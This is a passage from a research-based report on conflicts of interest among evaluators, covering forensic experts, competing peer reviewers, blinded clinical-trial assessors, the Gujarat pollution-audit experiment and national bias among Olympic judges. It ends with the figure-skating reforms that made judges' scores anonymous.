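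The experts used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which requires judging traits such as superficial charm, and the Static-99R, a more structured tool for estimating a sex offender's risk of committing another crime. On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave psychopathy scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. In research settings, two experts who score the same person are within two points of each other 92% of the time.

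The researchers also compared every prosecution expert's score with every defense expert's, as a court might. The prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, while ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. Six points can matter a great deal because evaluators usually treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of danger.

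The effect was weaker on the Static-99R. According to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a blog post about the experiment, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files. This suggests clear scoring rules reduce the bias by leaving less to the judge's discretion.

This is probably the best experiment on the effect of being hired, because the participants were professionals doing their usual work for real money and thought their scores would have consequences. It also shows that a lawyer can get a favorable score from an expert without picking one who already leaned that way. An organizer who picks friendly judges and then pays them may get both effects at once. These results are averages, though, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* quotes Murrie's caution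 that not every expert showed the bias.

The researchers later sent the participants their scores so they could see how they compared. Most still thought the problem lay with others. Public employees suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected the experienced. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a "blind spot". The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia was similarly confident of his own impartiality in 2004, when he refused to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a friend he had recently gone duck hunting with. He may have been impartial, but biased judges tend to be just as confident that they are.

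Asking experts to reason more carefully hasn't helped much so far. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Each participant read that the defense, the court or a lawyer on the accuser's side had retained them. Half then used a method from intelligence analysis, in which they listed the possible explanations in a table and checked each piece of evidence against all of them.

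The side participants were given had no significant effect on how credible they found the accusation, but the defense's experts gave more weight to evidence that undermined the accuser's statement. The structured method made no significant difference to the credibility judgments or to which evidence participants emphasized. Otzipka and Volbert also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one series, Sauerland and colleagues produced the bias with letters from the two sides, but telling people to consider evidence both for and against the statement didn't reduce it. Arbiyah and colleagues tried similar letters and couldn't produce the bias.

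Simply assigning judges a side doesn't always change their final scores. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, it changed judges' reasons more than their ratings. This matters on a panel that discusses cases, because the other judges will hear a one-sided selection of the evidence.

### Reviewers who compete with authors

The agents and forensic experts had an interest in helping someone. A judge may also gain by holding someone back, as when researchers review papers that compete with their own.

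Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, recreated that situation in a laboratory. One of the three explains the design in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, each participant also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10. High-scoring pictures went on display and earned money for their artists. In one version, each displayed picture earned a fixed amount. In the competitive version, the successful artists shared the money, so a reviewer could gain by keeping other people's work out.

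Reviewers in the competitive version of the experiment gave lower scores to pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, and they agreed with each other less. RealKM's *Brain power* (2016) reports that the rejection rate rose by 20%.

Stricter reviewing didn't make the competitive exhibitions better on average, because reviewers rejected more of the good pictures along with the bad ones. Balietti and colleagues measured quality by having 620 outsiders recruited online rate the pictures, which produced 23,627 ratings. Competition did lead people to draw more varied and innovative pictures. A prize can therefore encourage good work even while it makes the judging less fair, so an organizer might keep the prize but find other judges.

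The reviewers didn't know who had drawn a picture, and the artists didn't know who had reviewed it. The reviewers were still biased because they could see when a picture competed with their own. To prevent this, the blinding needed to hide which pictures were competitors, not just who drew them.

The marking down was plausibly deliberate, as The Conversation's account says, since the reviewers knew how the money worked and had no client whose viewpoint they might have adopted. But the experiment had no equivalent of Moore and colleagues' private valuation, so a reviewer who gave a rival's picture a 4 may have thought it deserved a 7, or may have looked harder for its faults and found them.

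*On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) cites the experiment as a reason to design conference reviewing so that reviewers gain nothing by scoring strategically, which is also the aim of impartial selection rules.

The fall in agreement can alert an organizer to bias. If some reviewers are rivals and others aren't, their scores for the same picture will spread out. If the reviewers are all employees who want a high score for their company's record, their bias won't show up as disagreement because it pushes every score in the same direction.

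### Predicting a winner and weighing the evidence

Sometimes people's only connection to an outcome is that they want it to happen. Psychologists call the effect of this preference on their expectations desirability bias, or wishful thinking. Park, Windschitl and colleagues found in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* that the size of the bias depends on how the experimenter phrases the question.

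In one experiment, 269 students watched about six minutes of a close college basketball game between a red team and a white team. A coin flip had assigned each student a team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by a point. The researchers asked some students which team would win and others which team was more likely to win. Both questions had the same two answers, and logically a student should pick the same team for either one.

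When asked to predict the winner, 75.4% of students chose their own team, compared with 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win, a result that shows no bias. The difference came from students assigned to the white team, which most people thought was in the weaker position. Among these students, 74% of those asked for a prediction chose white, but only 31% of those asked which team was more likely to win did. Students assigned to the red team mostly chose red under either question because the evidence already favored it.

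Park and colleagues think that people take a request for a prediction as permission to go with a hunch, while a question about likelihood directs them to the evidence. In a separate survey of 101 people, respondents did see the prediction question as asking more for a hunch, though the difference was small. The researchers hadn't preregistered the basketball experiment, meaning they hadn't recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They did preregister a later experiment about an endurance race, which included 314 students after exclusions and showed the same pattern. The wording seems to matter for professionals too. Park and colleagues cite a study by Milkov in which many petroleum experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they put the chance of success below 30%.

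A cautious organizer might therefore ask judges which ruling the evidence better supports, rather than whether the forecaster "got it right". This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments was ruling on a past event. Changing the question also has limits, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments gave careful numerical estimates and were still biased. Those agents had spent time working for a client, while the students had only been hoping for a candy bar.

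### Small payments and artificial tasks

The stakes in these experiments, such as candy bars and $3 bonuses, were much smaller than those that worry people about real panels. A judge on a real panel may own shares worth more than her annual salary, which gives her a stronger reason to skew her score. But larger stakes often come with larger deterrents. None of Moore and colleagues' participants could lose a license or go to prison for fraud, and some economists argue that the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep auditors honest.

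Moore and colleagues doubt that these forces balance. An auditor knows her client and will soon feel the consequences of an unfavorable report. A lawsuit is unlikely and would come years later, and the investors who would suffer are strangers to her. Penalties also do little to prevent sincere bias.

Inexperience or one odd task is unlikely to explain the bias, since it appeared among auditors, forensic experts, students and people who answered newspaper advertisements, and in valuations, risk scores and reviews of pictures. It was weak or absent on the more structured Static-99R and when students judged which team was more likely to win, so it seems to depend on how much discretion the question leaves. The laboratory results can't establish how large the bias is in practice.

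An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested how pay and independence affected auditors doing their real jobs. But laboratory experiments are better for learning whether judges believe their own scores.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

A common remedy is to keep the judge on the panel but make her disclose her stake, so that others can discount what she says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, found that disclosure can make advice worse. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave higher figures than those who kept it secret. Participants discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough.

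The three researchers offer two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that exaggeration is fairer once she has warned them.

Later experiments don't all agree. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports the result stated in its title. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to do so. The coin experiment couldn't have shown this benefit because its advisers had no way to give up their conflict. This supports announcing a disclosure rule before people join a panel, while they can still sell their shares or decline the invitation.

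Even when the investor honestly discloses that she owns shares, readers don't know how many points to take off her score, and she can't tell them. In Moore and colleagues' pay experiment, subtracting the bias that the agents admitted to would have left most of it in place.

Disclosure is more useful to an organizer than to a reader, because an organizer who learns about the shares before the panel meets can ask the investor to withdraw instead of having to estimate the effect of the shares.

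## Field trials of blinded graders and of independently paid graders

Hiding a forecast from the judges or asking an investor to withdraw from judging takes some effort, so an organizer will want to know how much these measures change scores in practice. Most of the evidence on blinding comes from medicine, where researchers have compared graders who knew which treatment a patient had received with graders who didn't. The best evidence on independence comes from an experiment in Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories.

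### Grading the same patients twice

A randomized clinical trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo or the usual care. An assessor then judges how each patient did, which often takes discretion, as when an ulcer is almost closed or a patient walks a little better than before. An assessor who knows that a patient had the new treatment, and hopes that it works, is in much the same position as an employee grading a colleague's forecast.

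Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for trials in which assessors who knew the treatment and assessors who didn't had judged the same patients on the same yes-or-no outcome. They found 25 and obtained usable results for 21, with 4,391 patients. Both kinds of assessor had judged every patient in 13 of these trials and most patients in the other eight, so differences between patients can't explain much of the difference between the two sets of grades.

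The review measures bias with a ratio of odds ratios, which is the unblinded assessor's odds ratio divided by the blinded assessor's. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group. The blinded assessor counts 40 failures, such as unhealed wounds, in the treatment group and 50 in the comparison group. The odds of failure are 40 to 60 in the treatment group and 50 to 50 in the comparison group, so the odds ratio is 0.67. A lower odds ratio favors the treatment. The unblinded assessor agrees about the comparison group but counts only 30 failures in the treatment group, which gives an odds ratio of 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios is therefore 0.43 divided by 0.67, or 0.64. A ratio of 1 would mean that knowing the treatment made no difference.

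The average across the 21 trials was also 0.64, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96, which means that the data are compatible with an average exaggeration as large as 57% or as small as 4%. The unblinded assessors favored the new treatment in 15 of the 21 trials. (Odds ratios make the bias look larger than a simple comparison of failure rates does. On that measure, the exaggeration was 22%.)

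The same group later applied this design to scores on measurement scales (2013) and to the time until an event such as a relapse (2014). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such research, gives both results. On scales, unblinded assessors made treatments look better by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40), where a standard deviation is the typical spread of patients' scores. For time to an event, the equivalent of the ratio above was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews found exaggeration of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. The 68% is presumably for scales, since the other two reviews account for 27% and 36%.

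The three reviews found effects in the same direction, which is reassuring, but they used the same method, so any flaw in it would affect all three. The blinded and unblinded assessors often differed in more than whether they were blinded. For example, one might be a physician who examined the wound and the other a nurse who saw a photograph of it weeks later. Hróbjartsson and colleagues listed five such problems in advance, and every trial had at least one, though the problems didn't clearly affect the results. They also used blinding in their own review. Before some of them scored how subjective each outcome was, colleagues blanked out every comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors in the trial reports.

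### Few disagreements, large bias

In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients. The bias came from a small number of disagreements, mostly in the same direction. Reclassifying a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed it. One well-known trial tested plasma exchange, a way of filtering the blood, for multiple sclerosis. The treatment had a significant effect only in the grades of the neurologists who knew who had received it, and reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have removed the discrepancy between the two sets of grades.

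A panel's organizer therefore can't take a high rate of agreement as evidence that the score is unbiased, especially on a short record, where a single ruling matters.

The unblinded assessors were also more lenient towards everyone, recording 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the comparison groups. A clinical trial partly corrects for this because it measures the difference between the groups, which cancels out any leniency they share. A company that grades only its own forecasts has no comparison group, so its score includes all of its judges' leniency. This is another reason to mix in other firms' forecasts, because the company's lead over its rivals may still be about right even if the judges are lenient towards everyone.

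One would expect the bias to be larger when the outcome is more subjective and when the assessor cares more about the result. The evidence for the first is suggestive. The ratio was 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95) among trials with highly subjective outcomes and 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54) among those with moderately subjective ones. The forensic experts likewise showed less bias on the tool with stricter rules. But the difference between the two groups of trials could easily be chance (p = .27). On the second, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no link between the bias and how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial (p = .60). But 21 trials are few for such a test, and they had to infer each assessor's involvement from the published report.

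The researchers suspect that some of the trials had neutral assessors and others had assessors who badly wanted the treatment to work. In that case, 36% understates the bias of an assessor with strong hopes. They also warn against correcting other trials by that amount, because the bias can favor the old treatment instead. In one eye infection trial that compared a new pill with the older infusion of the same drug, the unblinded assessments strongly favored the infusion.

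Patients who report their own symptoms are also judges with a stake in the outcome. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who know which treatment they received exaggerate its benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for assessors using scales. Some of the extra benefit they report may be real rather than a grading error, since patients who expect to feel better may actually feel better.

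### Why comparisons between trials find less

A much larger study, called MetaBLIND, reached a different result. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, with Hróbjartsson as last author, describe it in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020). They selected 142 meta-analyses, which pool several trials of the same question, that included both blinded and unblinded trials, for a total of 1,153 trials. They then checked whether the unblinded trials reported larger benefits.

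For assessors of subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01, which means almost no difference. The degree of subjectivity had no clear effect either. Other comparisons between trials have found similar results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four earlier comparisons, and *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* made a similar comparison for side effects. The table shows their results alongside those of the paired reviews.

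| What the researchers compared | Ratio (1 means no bias) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, yes-or-no outcomes | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Same patients, time to an event | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| Different trials, subjective outcomes (MetaBLIND) | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Different trials, subjective and objective outcomes together | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| Different trials, subjective side effects | 1.01 | 0.92 to 1.11 |

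The intervals for yes-or-no outcomes and for MetaBLIND overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so both results are compatible with an average exaggeration of 4% to 14%. But the central estimates are far apart, and several things could explain the difference.

One is confounding, which means that blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways that affect their results. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had about three times the odds of properly concealing which treatment the next patient would get, and twice the odds of having complete data. But these differences don't explain the missing bias very well. Sloppier trials tend to exaggerate benefits, so the unblinded trials should have shown larger benefits than the blinded ones, not similar ones. For confounding to hide the bias, some other difference would have to push the results in the opposite direction.

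Blinding might change who takes part in a trial. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* describes an Estonian study of hormone therapy after menopause. The researchers randomly assigned women to a blind or a non-blind trial before asking them to join. Education, smoking and clinic location influenced who joined, but in different ways in the two trials. In the placebo group, the women who joined had a lower risk of cerebrovascular disease than those who didn't, while the untreated group of the non-blind trial showed no such difference. If two trials that began with random assignment could end up with different kinds of women, trials run by different teams in different countries will differ even more, and in unpredictable directions.

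Misclassification is a second possible explanation. The MetaBLIND researchers had to infer from publications who was blinded to what. If a report didn't mention blinding or a placebo, they assumed there was none, and they grouped the 67 trials that remained unclear with the unblinded ones. Some of these trials probably used blinded assessors without reporting it. Such errors make the two groups more alike and move the ratio towards 1. Moustgaard and colleagues name confounding and misclassification as possible explanations, but also say that blinding may matter less than people think.

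The two projects also studied different kinds of medicine. About two thirds of the MetaBLIND trials tested drugs, whereas 15 of the 21 paired trials tested surgery or another procedure. A surgeon who assesses her own operation may well care more about the result than a doctor who assesses a drug that somebody else made. Trials that use two sets of assessors might also be unusual, perhaps because the researchers already suspected a bias. But an assessor who knows that a blinded colleague is grading the same patients has a reason to be careful, which would make the paired reviews understate the usual bias.

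*The impact of blinding on trial results* considers comparisons both between and within trials. Its own pooled comparisons between trials, covering 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, provide low-certainty evidence suggesting that trials without blinded assessors "may" overestimate benefits. From the comparisons within trials, it concludes with moderate certainty that such trials "probably" do.

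That ranking seems right. An organizer who wants to know whether a judge's knowledge changes her grade can test this more directly by having two people grade the same case than by comparing hundreds of trials that differ in many other ways. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to count on a large effect in every setting, but Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding until someone replicates their study.

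In the work on side effects, blinding the assessors made no difference, but blinding other people did. After the researchers left out trials with no side effects at all, the ratio was 0.64 for trials that hadn't blinded their patients and 0.68 for those that hadn't blinded the doctors and nurses, which suggests that these trials recorded fewer harms. The same confounding could affect these figures. But a patient who knows she is on the new drug may not mention a headache, and an assessor can't correct for a symptom she never hears about.

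### Adjudication committees and the evidence they receive

Large medical trials often have a central committee of specialists who decide from documents whether, for example, a reported heart attack was real. These committees are the closest thing in medicine to a panel that resolves forecasts. Their members don't treat the patients and usually don't know which treatment each patient received.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues left such trials out of their review for two reasons. The committee often knows what the unblinded hospital doctor had decided, which may influence its own decision. It also often looks only at the events that hospitals report, in which case it can reject a mistaken diagnosis of a heart attack but can't add a heart attack that a doctor overlooked or explained away.

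In one study of 10 large cardiovascular trials, blinded adjudicators had little effect on the results. The hospital doctors may have graded fairly, which is plausible because a stroke or a heart attack leaves less room for judgment than a healing wound. Or the committees may have inherited bias from the doctors' reports. Because the committees relied on those reports, their agreement with the doctors doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

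*Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes how a blinded committee's judgments can still be biased. If the researcher who summarizes each event for the committee knows the patient's treatment, they may play some details down and others up, and the committee will then judge from a slanted account. Preventing bias therefore requires both blinded judges and evidence that was not shaped by knowledge of the treatment.

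The forecasting company could make the same mistake. It might hire five outsiders and hide the forecasts from them, but let an employee compile the evidence. The panel will probably vote yes if she writes that the competitor "was serving customers in three cities" and no if she writes that the third location "had not opened to the public", even though both statements are true. The person who compiles the evidence therefore needs to be as blind, or as independent, as the panel.

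It is less clear whether unblinded judges are less biased when they have to reach a consensus. Only one of the 21 trials in the paired review required this, and it showed no bias, with a ratio of 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). Hróbjartsson and colleagues can't tell whether the consensus was the reason, and the result of one trial could easily be due to chance.

Blinding an assessor is cheap compared with the rest of a clinical trial, but many trials don't do it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of orthopaedic trauma trials, 90% of which had no blinded assessment. Blinding is more common in research on psychological therapy. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, 44 of which reported blinded assessors. Those included all 18 trials that relied on an assessor's ratings, where the risk of bias is greatest, but five of the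 18 didn't explain how they had kept the assessors blind. The method matters because a patient can easily reveal which treatment she received by mentioning her therapist in an interview.

### Reviewers who could see the authors' names

Scientific conferences have tested a different kind of blinding, which hides who did the work. WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, had always shown reviewers the authors' names. When someone asked the organizers of the 2017 conference to consider hiding them, they ran the experiment reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017). Each paper went to some reviewers who saw the authors' names and some who didn't.

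Reviewers who saw the authors' names were more likely than those who did not to give a positive review to a paper by a famous author (p = .027), from a top university (p = .012) or from a top company (p = .002). These reviewers had no obvious stake in the papers.

The names also influenced who reviewed what. Before reviewing starts, reviewers bid for the papers they want to read. Those who could see the names made about 22% fewer bids and directed more of them to papers from top universities and companies, so an unknown author's paper was more likely to go to someone who hadn't bid for it. A forecasting platform that lets judges choose which questions to resolve could have a similar problem, and could avoid it by assigning questions at random.

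The experiment doesn't establish which reviewers were right. An author who has written good papers before is more likely to have written another, so her name is some evidence of quality, and a reviewer with little time might reasonably use it. This defense doesn't work for resolving a forecast, because whether a competitor opened in three cities doesn't depend on who predicted it or how good her earlier predictions were.

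Hiding names also does not stop reviewers from marking down rival work. In the art exhibition experiment, reviewers did not know who had drawn the pictures they scored, but they still marked down the ones that competed with their own.

### Auditors whom the polluters paid

The judges discussed so far differed in what they knew, but researchers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, changed what judges stood to gain.

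Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator, which could fine the plant, close it or have its power cut off. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

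According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Most were textile factories, where taking and analyzing the required samples would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements.

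The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random, 233 plants, for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
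3. Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at the same spots for a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Everyone knew the odds of a re-check, but nobody knew in advance which readings it would cover.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

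Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system. The auditors didn't expect these re-checks and faced no consequences from them, so the results show how accurate the old audits were.

The clearest case is particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit. They reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges took measurements, they found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

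The colleges didn't find the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit, as they would have if plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. An auditor who invents a number has a reason to choose one just below the limit, since it clears the plant without looking remarkable. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors hadn't measured those either.

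Across all pollutants, about 56% of the readings at these plants met the standard, and the audits falsely reported another 29% as meeting it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The excess of readings just below the limit, which had been 27 points, fell by 19. Some cheating continued. For particulate matter, auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

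About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system contribute a lot to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

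The share of readings that met the standard barely changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mainly the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used the reports. It imposed its harshest penalties on fewer than 10% of violations below one and a half times the limit, but on more than 70% of those above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to pollute less, even if its auditor reported accurately.

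### Which parts of the reform worked

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If the plant still chose the auditor, central payment wouldn't stop it from looking for a lenient one. If nobody checked the readings, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the cost of sampling would still be tempted to make up the readings.

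The data rule out the explanation that better auditors joined the new system. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. This also makes it unlikely that the extra income by itself made auditors more honest, since a richer firm would have had more resources for all its audits.

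The evidence on pay for accuracy, which began only in the second year, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, as one would expect if the plants were getting cleaner. At the start of the second year it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, then began to fall again. The bonuses are a likely cause, but the researchers hadn't randomized them. At about the same time, the auditors learned how accurate their first-year readings had been, and the researchers reassigned auditors to plants. Either change might explain part of the jump.

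The auditors in the new system were not blinded, since they visited the factory in person and knew who owned it and what legal limit it had to meet. The large fall in false reports came entirely from changing who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work.

Much of the misreporting looked deliberate, which may matter because auditors who invent readings can stop when they no longer gain from it. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments seemed to believe their biased valuations, so they couldn't simply choose to stop. But random assignment should also reduce sincere bias, because an auditor who doesn't depend on a client has less reason to adopt the client's point of view. The Gujarat results can't separate this effect from deterrence.

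The audit trial has other limits. Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues think some of the dirtiest plants under the old system avoided audits this way. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment just for that day. Finally, a pollution reading has a true value that a second laboratory can check, which isn't the case for every forecast.

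The costs seem manageable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that audits, re-checks and pollution control cost about $1,300 per plant, compared with benefits of $7,300, although they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Random re-checks as a deterrent

Re-checking every score would mean paying for all the work twice. Re-checking a random sample is cheaper, and it can deter a judge from inflating any score, since she doesn't know which ones someone will check.

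Suppose an auditor gains g from a false report, loses L if a re-check exposes it, and faces a re-check with probability q. A false report pays on average when g is greater than qL. If q is 20%, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter her. If a false report is worth 10,000 rupees to her, a penalty of 30,000 won't deter her, but losing her certificate probably will.

Repeated cheating is more likely to be caught. If an auditor files ten false reports and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, she avoids every re-check only about 11% of the time. If three forecasts in a record of twenty are inflated, an outsider who re-grades four at random has a 51% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is inflated, the chance is 20%, so a short record needs either more re-checks or a heavier penalty.

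Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that re-checks had an effect of their own. Under the old system, where auditors hadn't expected re-checks, firms reported more accurately after one took place at one of their plants. At plants under the new system, a recent re-check made no difference, presumably because auditors there already expected them.

A re-check can also differ from an honest judge's result. Pollution varies from day to day, and two careful people can read the same resolution criteria differently. The Gujarat bonus scheme averaged the gaps between an auditor's readings and the re-checks over several pollutants, so that honest errors would tend to cancel. An organizer could likewise check whether the company's judges are more generous than the re-graders over many forecasts, and not punish anyone for a single disagreement.

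In principle, the organizer can also use the re-graded sample to estimate how many points to take off, which she can't do from a disclosed stake alone. But a small sample gives a poor estimate. In some clinical trials, a blinded assessor grades a sample of the patients to check the unblinded grades, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this because the comparison has too little statistical power. Re-grading four forecasts may deter a judge from inflating scores, but it can't establish that the other sixteen scores are fair.

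The re-checkers also need to be independent. In Gujarat they came from colleges whose certificates meant they would never audit these plants, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients. Duflo and colleagues still warn that the benefits might fade after the two-year study if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

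## Expert panels with interests: sport, drug approval and the LIBOR rate

Figure skating had a famous case of collusion among judges in 2002. After the pairs event at that year's Winter Olympics, the French judge Marie-Reine Le Gougne said her country's skating federation had pressured her to favor the Russian pair, who beat the Canadians to the gold medal. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a duplicate gold. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* reports that the International Skating Union voted that June to change its judging system.

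Panel members rarely confess to bias, and researchers can't assign nationalities to skating judges at random, the way Murrie and colleagues assigned forensic experts to a side. Researchers therefore have to look for bias in the scores themselves, by comparing them with some benchmark for what a judge without a stake would have given. Sports panels, the committees that advise on new drugs in the United States, and the banks that used to set the LIBOR interest rate have all left records long enough to try this.

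### Judges and their compatriots

Researchers can measure national bias in judged sports by comparing each judge's scores with those of the rest of the panel. All the judges watch the same performance, so its quality can't explain why a judge consistently scores athletes from their own country higher than the other judges do. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) made this comparison for ski jumping and figure skating and found that judges in both sports favored their compatriots.

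Zitzewitz also found that the favoritism varied with the stakes and with how closely people were watching the event. At least some of it was probably deliberate, because an honest preference for the style of skating a judge grew up with shouldn't depend on how important the competition is.

The effect is small in points but large compared with how much judges normally disagree. In ski jumping, judges' scores for the same jump typically differ by about 0.3 points, and Science Norway describes favoritism of 0.22 points among one country's judges. According to Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022), Bouwens, Hofmann and Lechner put the advantage of having a compatriot on the jury at 0.3 style points or more, and estimated that it could change almost 20% of final rankings. (Some of those changes may be a single place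 far from the medals.)

The other judges' response matters as much as the favoritism itself. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, Zitzewitz (2014) explains that a ski jumper gets a higher score from a compatriot, but the other four judges each lower theirs slightly, which leaves the jumper no better off. If the compatriot adds 0.4 points, for example, the others cancel it by taking off 0.1 each.

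Zitzewitz compared figure skaters' scores at events with and without a compatriot on the panel, and found that the foreign judges also scored a skater higher when she had one. Most of the benefit of having a compatriot judge came from the rest of the panel. For example, if the compatriot on a panel of nine adds 0.2 points and each of the other eight judges adds 0.05, those eight contribute 0.4 of the 0.6 extra points.

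He interprets this as vote trading, in which a judge helps another country's skater and expects the favor back. Skaters also did better when they had compatriots judging other events, which fits vote trading better than the alternative explanation that a confident colleague swayed the foreign judges. A judge in the ice dance can offer members of the pairs panel something in return for their help, but she can't sway them by scoring first.

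The difference between the sports may come from who picks the judges. The international ski federation chose the judges for the Olympics and tended to pick the least biased. In skating, each national federation chose its own judges, and the most biased tended to get the job. Ski jumping judges were less nationalistic at minor competitions than at major ones, perhaps to protect their chances of going to the Olympics. Skating judges were more nationalistic at minor competitions.

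Ski jumping judges may have stopped correcting for a colleague's national bias. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, studied about 15,000 jumps from the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons and again found that judges favored compatriots, especially judges from more corrupt countries. But they found no significant change in the other judges' scores when a jumper had a compatriot on the panel. Organizers probably shouldn't count on honest judges to cancel a colleague's bias, particularly since those judges would have to guess how large it is.

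### Hiding which judge gave which score

After the 2002 scandal, the skating union enlarged the panels, made the scoring more objective and stopped revealing which judge had given which score. It argued that anonymity would discourage vote trading because judges could break their promises without being caught, so they would have no reason to trust each other's promises. A secret ballot protects voters from bribery in much the same way.

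But anonymity also stops journalists, rival teams and economists from identifying a biased judge. Zitzewitz compared judging before and after the reform in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014). Without names on the scores, someone who knows which countries have judges on a panel can still check whether skaters from those countries do better than usual. He found that the bias grew by about 20% after anonymity began.

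The union changed several things at once, so the comparison can't prove that anonymity caused the increase in bias. But bias rose even though the larger panels and more objective scoring should have reduced it, which is some evidence against anonymity.

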